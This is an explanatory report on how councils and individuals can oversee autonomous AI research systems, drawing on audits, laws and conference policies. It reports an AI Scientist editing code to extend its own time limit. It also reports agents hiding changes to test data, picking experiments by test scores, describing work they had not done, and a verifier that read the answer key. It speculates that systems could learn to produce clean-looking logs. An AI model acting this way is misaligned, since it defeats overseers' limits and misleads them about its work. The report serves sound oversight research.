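# Human oversight councils and their limits in supervising autonomous AI research systems

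## AI research systems and what it takes to oversee them

An AI research system proposes hypotheses, tests them by computation or in a laboratory, and reports the results, choosing many of the steps itself. Most such systems run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which developers connect to literature databases, programming tools and sometimes laboratory equipment. Oversight means that people watch the system, question what it does, and correct or stop it where needed. Standing bodies already oversee human researchers in this way. Ethics boards approve studies on people, biosafety committees review work with pathogens, and independent monitors can recommend that a clinical trial stop early. As AI takes on more research, many people want similar councils to supervise it.

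Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, divide the use of AI in science into three stages. In the first, scientists use AI as a tool under direct supervision. In the second, where they placed science at the start of 2026, AI agents plan and carry out tasks with partial autonomy while people monitor them. In the third, which they expect before long, AI would conduct research without substantial human supervision. These stages are approximate, because a single system can complete one part of a project unaided and depend entirely on people for another.

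### A system that works only in software

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, does machine learning research, where an experiment is usually just a program. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases of its work.

A person names a subfield, and the system builds an archive of research directions within it, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. It searches published papers to discard ideas too close to existing work, then writes code and runs experiments. One version of the system starts from a working program that people supply, while the other writes its own and explores by tree search, trying variants of the code, keeping the best one and branching again from it. This search first produces a working version and tunes its settings, then moves to the main experiments,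 and ends with ablations, removing parts of the method to see which matter. After each experiment, the system writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. It then turns the notes and plots into a paper, filling in a blank conference template section by section and searching the literature over 20 rounds for papers to cite. Finally, an AI reviewer writes five separate reviews of the paper and a verdict based on all five.

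Yamada and colleagues report that this AI reviewer performs on a par with people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on papers that deserve acceptance and papers that deserve rejection, was 66 per cent on papers from 2025. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier consistency experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. However, human reviewers accepted 17 per cent of the papers they should have rejected by the experiment's standard, whereas the AI reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the papers it should have rejected. Its balanced accuracy was still as high because it rarely rejected a good paper. The human and AI figures come from different sets of papers, so the comparison is loose, but a reviewer with this pattern of errors is more useful for ranking a system's output than for keeping bad work out.

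To test the system on human reviewers, the team submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. The organisers and the ethics board of the University of British Columbia consented. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. The team judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

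People set the theme for this test and, at each stage, picked the most promising outputs. They checked that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and that the formatting was right. They changed nothing in the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering affected only the cost, since without it the same three papers would have appeared among a larger number. That is true of the papers but not of the success rate, because one in three is the rate among outputs that people had already selected and whose code they had checked. The workshop's scores therefore depend partly on people having read the code. An accepted paper can still have flaws that are visible only in the system's logs.

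### A system tied to a laboratory

Robin is an AI research system from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

The user gives Robin the name of a disease. Robin sends general questions about it to a literature-search agent named Crow, whose answers lead to ten possible disease mechanisms. For each mechanism, Crow writes a report on a laboratory test that could model it. An AI judge compares the reports two at a time and ranks them. For macular degeneration, the top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs that might do this. A second search agent evaluated each drug, and the judge ranked those too.

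The scientists then took over, picking five candidates from the top of the list, growing the cells and running the test. They followed Robin's plan except that they used fluorescent beads as the debris, because those were what they could get. They uploaded the data and specified the type of analysis, and an agent named Finch wrote and ran the code. Finch's results vary from run to run even on identical data, so Robin can launch ten analyses and look for a consensus. Robin used the results to propose a follow-up experiment and a new set of drugs, ten of which the scientists tested. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, performed best.

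Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis over untreated cells. A human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The drug may well deserve further study on either result, but the first figure is more than four times the second. Ghareeb and colleagues give the larger figure in the text and the smaller one in a parenthesis that refers to the supplement. They describe the two methods as similar except for a minimal background correction, which makes the gap hard to explain. A reader who had only the larger figure could not have found the discrepancy, because finding it required a specialist to reanalyse the raw data.

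People also did much of the remaining work. Finch relied heavily on instructions refined by domain experts, and Robin's experimental outlines were not precise enough for a laboratory to follow directly. *FlowSearch* (2025), a paper on another research system, notes that people also finalised the manuscript. The language model in charge was free to choose its steps, but it called its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the team replaced it with a fixed script. Robin's autonomy was in what it proposed and how it interpreted the data.

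Google's Co-Scientist stops earlier in the process. A scientist states a goal in plain language, and a group of agents generates hypotheses, criticises them, ranks them in a tournament and refines the winners. The scientist can add ideas or redirect the search at any time. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory support for its hypotheses in three areas of biomedicine, with experts involved in all three. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the leukaemia experiments in that work as evidence for the particular hypotheses that scientists tested in cell lines, not for autonomous experimentation or a benefit to patients. Machines can do the bench work in narrower settings. The same paper describes ChemAgents, a system that physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory.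 People had prescribed all seven tasks.

*Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and Robin as all retaining human expert oversight, but that oversight differed widely. In one case, people chose among outputs and read code. In another, they swapped a reagent and redid an analysis, and in the third, they steered a conversation.

### Four conditions for oversight

What would a person need in order to do this work properly? Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, take up the question through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They name four conditions:

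- Knowledge: the overseer understands what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the overseer can see and interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use, as well as the final output.
- Control: the overseer can direct the system, for instance by restricting its access to data or requiring confirmation before certain actions.
- Timely intervention: the overseer can pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work before errors compound.

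An invented case shows how each can fail. An AI research system tests coatings meant to protect steel from rust. It runs a salt-spray chamber around the clock, measures the samples and chooses the next batch from the results. One Friday evening it labels the four worst readings for the leading coating as sensor faults, drops them, and plans the weekend's batches around that coating, which does not work. Marta, a corrosion chemist, is responsible for the system.

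If Marta lacks knowledge, she reads the note about four sensor faults and moves on, because nobody has told her that this system tends to mislabel poor readings as faults. If she lacks observation, she knows about that weakness, but her screen shows only the average without the excluded readings. If she lacks control, she knows about the weakness and can see the excluded readings, but she can only approve or reject the finished report. If she cannot intervene in time, she has everything else she needs, but when she opens the log on Monday, the system has already used up the steel she would have needed to repeat the test.

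Passi and Singh think builders put most of their effort into intervention, some into control, and too little into knowledge and observation. They attribute this to two things: a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and the market rewards products that finish the job without interruption. The person who can intervene then risks becoming what they call, in the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term, a "moral crumple zone", someone better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm.

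In one benchmark task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and passed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Only a review of the procedure exposed the shortcut, which could have produced a badly wrong answer on another set of flies, with an equally tidy output file.

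Reviewing a system's procedures is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Asking the system to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An overseer needs the execution record (the logs, code, intermediate results and discarded experiments, as distinct from the paper the system writes) and a way to find the important parts of it.

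Overseers who watch a system while it runs face the same reading problem, but with a deadline. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory dealt with this by checking a few telling signs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he plotted the two front legs against time. If the lines did not alternate, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. This check is quick and easy, and it catches many errors but not all of them. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

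An overseer can also shape the work beforehand, which Passi and Singh call steering, but it is hard to decide how much to specify. Sparse instructions leave the method to the agent, while detailed ones take expert time and can give away so much of the answer that the agent's success means little. Limits set in advance offer little protection if the system can rewrite them. When experiments in an early version of the AI Scientist ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

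Better systems will fail less often, but Passi and Singh do not expect them to be easier to oversee, and they may be right. People who see a system succeed a hundred times stop checking it closely. This is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control consists of technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight examines what has already happened, or works at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them, or create incentives against repeating them. Control includes limits set before a run, such as a hard cap on what a system may spend. Oversight includes reading logs after a run, appeals against automated decisions,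 and schemes for reporting near misses.

Anomaly detection, in which software alerts a person to unusual behaviour, counts as oversight, but it prevents harm only if that person has some control over the system. Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight always requires control. Passi and Singh use "oversight" in its broader and more common sense, which includes setting limits and stopping a run. The distinction between oversight and control still matters for any committee. A board that reads logs every quarter can discover a failure and demand a fix, but it cannot prevent one unless somebody has a working stop switch and acts on the board's word. Manheim and Homewood also cite a study of company directors by Cullen and Brennan, which found that boards cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once.

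Control and after-the-fact oversight both have requirements that are hard to meet in research. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time what to allow. Engineers can define the limits completely for a fuel injector, but they mostly cannot for a system whose purpose is to try things nobody has tried. After-the-fact oversight needs an auditor who can work out from the record what happened, and Manheim and Homewood warn that even careful human review misses errors when the reviewer does not understand the system well enough.

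The usual compromise is a human in the loop, a person who must approve, or can interrupt, what an automated system does. Manheim and Homewood accept that this can work where designers build the system around the person's judgement and can make the case that it does what they intend, but often the person is there only as a formality.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, though the provision is not yet in force. Its aim, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the 2024 wording on activemind.legal, the overseer must be able to, among other things, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system in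 a safe state with a stop button or something similar. This list is close to Passi and Singh's four conditions. Its weak point is timing, because a stop button is of little use if the overseer learns of the problem too late.

A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

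Most AI research systems will probably fall outside these requirements anyway. Article 2(6) of the Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose product that scientists use does not qualify for this exclusion, but scientific research is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III. A laboratory that runs something like Robin therefore has no general duty under Article 14 to put a competent person in charge of it. Any such duty would have to come from elsewhere, such as a funder, a journal, the laboratory's own institution or the law on medical products.

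The United Kingdom has only proposals on this question so far. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called in September for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It also wrote that putting a human in the loop does not by itself amount to "meaningful human involvement". It argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system's output has not already shaped. The committee was discussing automated decisions about people, but its argument readily applies to research, since a scientist who reads an AI-written paper before the data starts from the system's conclusion.

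Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's line and adds a condition from engineering. The reviewer must also have permission to act on a dissenting view and the practical power to do so in the time available. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, also cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies often assume abilities that, on the evidence, people do not reliably have, and can give false reassurance about flawed systems.

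### What a council is, and six ways to compare them

One remedy for the weakness of a lone overseer is to give the job to a council, a standing group of people with a defined duty to review research or AI systems. It may be called a board, committee, trust or panel. A council can bring together expertise that no single reviewer has, and it can hold powers that a junior scientist would hesitate to use. It must still meet the four conditions. Even a council of distinguished members lacks observation, as Marta did, if it sees only finished papers.

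Councils differ most obviously in when they act. Some review work before it begins and can withhold prior approval, the permission researchers need to start. Others follow work under way and hold stopping authority, the power to halt it or to recommend a halt that the people in charge normally follow. A third group examines finished work and can correct the record or change the rules for next time, but can no longer prevent the original harm. Early review gives a council the most power to prevent harm but the least information, because a research plan describes only what somebody expects to happen. The information is even more limited with an AI research system, which may choose its actual experiments after the council has approved the plan.

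Beyond timing, six features settle most of what a council can achieve:

- What triggers review. Some councils see every project of a certain kind, and others act only on a complaint, an alarm or a request from the organisation they supervise. If the developer decides what to refer, the council may never hear about the cases that matter.
- What evidence it sees. This could be a plan, a finished paper, a summary by the developer or the full execution record. Robin's 7.5-fold figure looks quite different to someone who also has the raw data.
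- What it may decide. Powers range from publishing an opinion to stopping the work, and a recommendation can carry real force if people have a habit of following it.
- Who appoints and pays it. Members who owe their seats and fees to the organisation under review have a reason to be agreeable, and that organisation may be able to replace them.
- How fast it acts. A monthly meeting may suit a laboratory that grows cells for a week before each test. Software can finish many rounds of experiments between two meetings.
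- How much it can review. Review capacity is the number of items a council can examine properly in a given time.

Two outside bodies had a say in the AI Scientist's workshop test. The university's ethics board approved the test in advance, presumably because the workshop's reviewers were taking part in an experiment, which is a question about the treatment of people more than the conduct of an AI system. The reviewers judged the manuscripts at the end. Nothing in the account by Yamada and colleagues suggests that either body monitored the system while it ran. The developers monitored it, and they had an interest in its success.

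There were also only three papers. *FlowSearch* puts the cost of a paper from the original AI Scientist at about $15, so $15,000 would pay for a thousand. A reviewer who spent half a day on each, which is not long if the job includes reading the code, would need 500 working days to review them all.

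## Two AI scientist systems audited: what the paper shows and what the logs show

A reviewer could assess AI-written papers much faster by ignoring the code. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much that reviewer would miss. The Carnegie Mellon University study appeared in PNAS in October. The team first set traps for two AI research systems to see whether they would take shortcuts that a reader of the finished paper could not detect. It then gave an AI auditor a set of papers, with and without the execution records, and counted how often the auditor was right.

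The first system was The AI Scientist v2, the version of Sakana's system that writes its own code and explores by tree search. The second was Agent Laboratory, which reviews literature, plans, prepares data, runs experiments and writes a report, with as much or as little human feedback as the user wants. Both are open source, so the team could inspect every step. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives many of the detailed counts.

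### An invented task

Language models are trained on much of the public web, so a research system that does well on a famous dataset may be reproducing answers from its training data. The team therefore invented a problem, symbolic pattern reasoning, that it believes appears nowhere online. Each example is a row of symbols with different shapes and colours, and a hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". For example, a rule could accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red, it has an even number of squares, and its first triangle comes before its first circle. The research system has to devise a method that uses labelled examples to learn how to sort the rows, test the method, and write a paper.

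Because the team made the data, it knew how hard each dataset was, which labels were wrong and what score an honest method could reach. Real research has no such answer key. But the task is a toy problem. Luo and colleagues expect the same weaknesses on other tasks, because the weaknesses don't depend on coloured shapes, but they advise caution when extending the results to other systems and fields.

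The tests rely on a machine learning convention. Researchers split their data into a training set, from which the method learns; a validation set, which they use to compare versions and tune settings; and a test set, which they put aside until the end. The test score predicts performance on new data only if nobody has used it to make choices during development.

### Four traps

Benchmarks are standard datasets for comparing methods, and a weak method looks better on easy ones. The team built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to pick four. The list showed a supposed best score to date for each dataset, which was lower for harder datasets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82 per cent of those it took the first four datasets on the list. Without the scores, it did so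 80 per cent of the time. The scores did affect the choices of The AI Scientist v2, which took 47 per cent of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had the scores and 18 per cent when it did not.

Agent Laboratory tended to choose datasets by their position on a list. Because the order was random, this did not inflate its results, but it is still a poor way to choose evidence. A reader of the paper would see the four datasets named but would not learn how they were chosen.

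The team next tested for data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. They secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so without leakage, test accuracy could not go much above 80 or 70 per cent. In 20 runs of each system, the team found no sign that either had looked at the test data. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three runs and 97 per cent in a fourth. It had tested its method on a smaller sample of the data, or on new data it had made up, and its papers did not always mention this.

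Agent Laboratory did something similar twice. In one run it used only part of the test data and scored 71 per cent, where the ceiling was 70. In another it generated its own dataset, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change. The second run scored 66 per cent, which would not make an alert reader suspicious in the way a perfect score on noisy data might.

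To test for metric misuse, the team defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy weights each row by the number of different shapes in it, then divides the total weight of the correctly sorted rows by the total weight of all rows. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The team then mislabelled 30 per cent of the test rows with the most shapes, or of those with the most colours, so that one measure fell further than the other. A system that chose metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher score.

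Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the other would have looked better. When they listed the colour-weighted measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs. In another 16 it reported neither and substituted measures nobody had asked for. Luo and colleagues call this instability and found no clear evidence of deliberate gaming. The test had ten runs for each combination of noise and listing order, so it could have detected a strong tendency to report the more flattering measure but might have missed a weak one.

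The most serious result concerns selecting experiments after seeing their test scores. Both systems produce many candidate experiments and have a language model pick the most promising. The team took sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and recorded which one the model picked. It then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation had the worst test score. A model that ignored test scores, as it should, would have picked the same candidate both times.

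The share of trials in which Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate fell from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent, with 200 trials in each condition. For The AI Scientist v2 it fell from 82 to 31.5 per cent, and the system picked the worst candidate 49 per cent of the time, having never picked it before. A human researcher who followed the usual rule would not have seen the test scores yet, though one who saw such contradictory scores might also hesitate.

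Suppose a system tries 20 methods that are all truly 70 per cent accurate and tests each on 1,000 new examples. Chance alone will typically shift each score by about a point and a half either way, and the best of the 20 will usually score about 73 per cent. A paper that reports only the best method would overstate its accuracy, even though the system did measure that score. Readers would need to know about the other 19 to judge the result.

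This happened because both systems included the test scores in what the selecting model read. The fault is in the system's design, so anyone who reads the design once learns something about every paper the system will write. This also takes much less work than finding the same fault in each paper separately.

### The auditor with and without the logs

To see whether a reviewer could catch such flaws, the team built an auditor from a language model and a set of detection rules for each type of flaw. It checked for the four flaws above and for undisclosed changes to the dataset. Half the studies in the test set were flawed. The cases of biased benchmark choice and selection after the fact had occurred naturally, but the team had to plant the cases of data leakage and metric misuse, for instance by editing the code so that the training data included the test set. Some of the undisclosed dataset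 changes were natural and others were planted.

The auditor was right 53.7 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, barely better than chance, and 81.5 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed studies caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.81. The paper-only accuracy and F1 score together imply that the auditor missed roughly two-thirds of the flawed studies when it lacked the logs and code.

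The logs help because they contain the experiments that the paper leaves out, and the code shows which data the system used. In the 2025 version of the test, access to these records raised the auditor's detection of selection after the fact from 32 to 67 per cent, and of data leakage from 47 to 83 per cent.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) offers similar evidence from a very different experiment, in which 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. In a journal that the agents ran, AI referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected drafts, because those drafts disclosed the weakness. During a pause in refereeing, the journal's AI editor instead read the code of three submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a mismatch between code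 and claim in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.

The PNAS result has limits that matter for a council. The auditor was a model, so the study doesn't measure how well a panel of human experts would do. Experts might notice an implausible result in a paper, or they might tire halfway through a log. The model also had rules for the particular flaws in the test set. Luo and colleagues describe it as a rule-guided forensic tool and warn that it may fail on new kinds of misconduct, especially any that leave no trace in the records. The audited systems are also older ones. In the 2025 version, The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now far behind the frontier.

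The balanced test set matters most in practice. Suppose a council receives 1,000 studies, of which 100 are flawed, and the auditor is right 81.5 per cent of the time on flawed and sound studies alike. (An F1 score of 0.81 is about what equal error rates would produce.) It catches about 82 flawed studies and misses 18. It also flags about 167 of the 900 sound ones, so two flags in three are false. The 2025 version gives the error rates separately, and they lead to a worse result:

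| Auditor | Flawed studies caught, of 100 | Sound studies flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, paper and records | 82 | 167 | 33% |
| 2025, paper and records | 78 | 270 | 22% |
| 2025, paper only | 47 | 399 | 11% |

The paper-only auditor is almost useless here because the studies it flags are flawed about as often as the studies overall, which is one in ten. An auditor with the records is good enough to decide which studies a person should look at first, but its result alone is not enough to reject a study.

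### Newer agents

Newer systems do better, but most still fail. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a good follow-up must contain. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 follow-ups. They had the original code and data, knew all the conditions, and had no time limit. An AI judge checked each paper against the agent's code and logs.

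Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed. No paper met all the scientists' conditions. The check is strict, since a paper fails if it fails any single item, and the judge was GPT-6 Astra, the model with the most passing papers.

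In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore does not look like simple favouritism, but the pass rate depends heavily on the grader.

They also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Because these numbers were misattributed rather than invented, a program that only checks whether a reported number appears in the files accepts 87 to 95 per cent of them. To catch them, an auditor has to establish which run produced each number.

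Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to verify numbers by comparing the words around them with the labels in the result files. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it could certify fewer than a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were also fine. A council that treated "not verified" as "false" would wrongly reject more numbers than it rightly rejected.

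The share of flawed work also changes the earlier arithmetic. If 84 per cent of studies were flawed, as in this benchmark, only about 4 per cent of the PNAS auditor's flags would be false, but it would miss about 155 flawed studies in every thousand it checked. A council needs some idea of how common flaws are before it can decide how far to trust a flag or the absence of one.

### Errors that only a specialist would recognise

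A rule can prohibit training on test data, but other errors are errors only by the standards of a particular field. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent used one fly to represent the whole group. This shortcut was plainly visible in the record, but a reader could recognise it only by knowing that the laboratory first averages each fly separately.

Another task in the same laboratory shows how many such conventions a small analysis can contain. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. It had to convert positions from the video into speeds, smooth out the noise and label anything below 20 as stance. It then had to check a second file for when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless when it moves its legs to groom itself. The two files also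 had to match frame by frame, and the counting error that shifts every label can occur unnoticed at this step.

The lead researcher accepted that a trained classifier might work as well as a fixed cutoff, but he could see the cutoff as a line on the graph and judge whether it made sense. It seems sensible for any laboratory that hands analysis to an agent to choose methods partly because a person can check them.

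In a small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with sparse ones, but it cost more to run. Detailed instructions can give away the method, so an execution record should include them. Otherwise, a reviewer cannot tell whether the system or its user worked out the method.

Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, ran an AI research system ten times on data from 325 people in a dementia study, refining their instructions as they went. At first the system read empty cells as zeros, so people who had no brain scan result were counted as having no amyloid, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and used a diagnostic threshold from the literature instead of the study's own. The team found these errors by repeatedly rerunning and auditing the analysis, and fixed them with clearer instructions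 and cleaner data. Checking the report against the code would not have been enough without someone who knew what an empty cell meant, because code can correctly implement a mistaken assumption.

### The case for requiring records

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code with every paper an AI system produces autonomously. They also want developers to keep these records and audit their own systems. The evidence for this is good, since reviewers without the records cannot reliably find the flaws, however much time they have. The records already exist in some form because the system generates them as it works.

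Developers often do not release their systems' logs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 working systems and found that 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent had released execution traces or random seeds, the numbers needed to repeat a run with the same random choices. A reviewer needs the traces to find out what a system did and how many times it tried, because code alone shows only what it could have done.

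A rule would have to specify which records to keep. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, point out that researchers who save only the final successful run may lose the alternatives that led to it. When an agent retries a failed step, it may only correct a file path, or it may change a quality threshold or the statistical comparison, which can change the conclusion. Ang and colleagues propose a reporting framework, THREAD-Bio, that links each claim to the original question, the data, the agent's decisions, the checks and the people who approved it. The framework does not require the model's private reasoning. They present it as a proposal, not an established standard.

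Logs take up storage, and companies may not want to share them because they could reveal how a proprietary system works. A council inside an institution could still see records that the public cannot. Passi and Singh advise organisations to secure access to the relevant logs and a right to independent assessment before they adopt an agent, so that access does not depend on the vendor's goodwill if something goes wrong.

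The logs may also become less reliable. The systems in the PNAS audit had no incentive to hide anything from their logs, but if developers start training systems to pass log audits, the systems may learn to produce logs that look clean. Records made automatically by the computer that runs the experiments would be harder to distort than notes written by the agent.

### Can people read the records?

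Human overseers mostly cannot check these systems' work in full. The agents in *Into the Unknown* worked for about 14 hours on each paper. Maier reports that in the community of 936 agents, a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. A person can use such a ledger to trace any one number to its source, but nobody could check them all.

In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present software to help people decide where to look in a collection of papers. They tried it on papers from FARS, an AI research system that ran for 417 hours starting in February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. Mission Control displays the collection as linked charts. One shows the spread of review scores, another shows which weaknesses tend to occur together, and others track topics and weaknesses over time. The last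 plots each paper's novelty against its review score, so a scientist can start with the papers that score high on both.

Pal and Mueller examined 103 papers, and about three-quarters had review scores between 5 and 6, which they class as acceptable. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and too little statistical testing. Some weaknesses, such as missing detail about methods, became less common as the system kept running, while others, such as testing on too narrow a range of data, became more common. A supervisor could use patterns like these to correct the system, but would struggle to find them by reading papers one at a time.

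However, Mission Control uses the papers and their AI-generated reviews, not the execution logs. It measures novelty by how rare a paper's keywords are within the collection. A paper that reported the best of 20 equally good methods could easily get a high review score and appear among the most promising. The PNAS audit suggests that this kind of flaw is hard to detect from papers alone. FARS had also published its code and intermediate files, and Pal and Mueller say a future version of Mission Control could include logs and execution traces.

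They also acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the AI reviews may compound each other. No domain experts have formally evaluated the tool, and the case study covers only one research system. The case study shows that the tool can produce informative charts, but it is still unknown whether the charts help scientists find more flawed papers or find them faster.

For now, the more promising arrangement is for an AI auditor to read every record and for people to investigate what it flags. As an indication of speed, the judge in *Into the Unknown* took about 28 minutes per paper. In the example of 1,000 studies, people would have about 250 to examine. At half a day each, that would take 125 working days instead of 500, and 18 flawed studies would still go undetected.

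## Expert committees and AI-generated results: how much people can review

A council would need months to read 1,000 AI-written studies, even with an AI auditor's help. In autumn 2026, two real committees had similar problems. One selects papers for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where most papers consist of mathematical proofs. The other is a group of five experts whom OpenAI approached with a proof about the theory behind the strong nuclear force.

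### Twice as many papers

STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings, and its public list shows 1,665 for 2027. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee, the 99 researchers who choose the papers, had forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. It had seen two neighbouring conferences, SODA and ITCS, grow by 50 and 66 per cent in a year. ICLR, the machine learning conference whose workshop accepted one of the AI Scientist's papers, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000.

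The committee explained that AI lets people write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it. It worried that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly. It also worried about quality, because researchers in the field know how high STOC's standards are and mostly hold back their weaker papers, but newcomers with an AI model may not. Its last worry was that speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their talks, which would make the talks of little use to people who go to STOC partly to learn from each other.

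After what it calls intense debates, the committee voted for several new rules, which it describes as experiments. Nobody may author more than five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers, because the committee wants them to stand behind their work and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Submissions are public, which discourages half-finished drafts and lets reviewers give papers to AI tools without breaking confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work.

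When the committee explained the rules, it called the paper the main thing under evaluation, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor video talk alone, however good the mathematics. Reviewers need not watch the videos. A recording is also a rather weak test of understanding, because authors may use AI to organise the talk and nobody interrupts them with a question, which is the situation the committee was worried about. Ten-minute live interviews would be a better test. They would take about 280 hours for all 1,665 papers, compared with about 690 hours to watch every video once, but they would be much harder to schedule.

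### The workload

A committee can estimate its workload with one multiplication:

hours needed = items × reviews per item × hours per review

If each STOC paper gets three eight-hour reviews, 800 papers take 19,200 hours, or about 194 for each of the 99 committee members, and 1,665 papers take 39,960 hours, or about 404 each. There are 13 weeks between the submission deadline on 2 November and the decisions on 1 February, so each member's load rises from about 15 hours a week to about 31. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but the committee has to find them, and other growing conferences recruit from the same pool.

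If the total reviewing time stayed at 19,200 hours, each review would get less than four hours. Conferences have to make decisions by a fixed date, so when they have too many papers, reviewers tend to read them less carefully.

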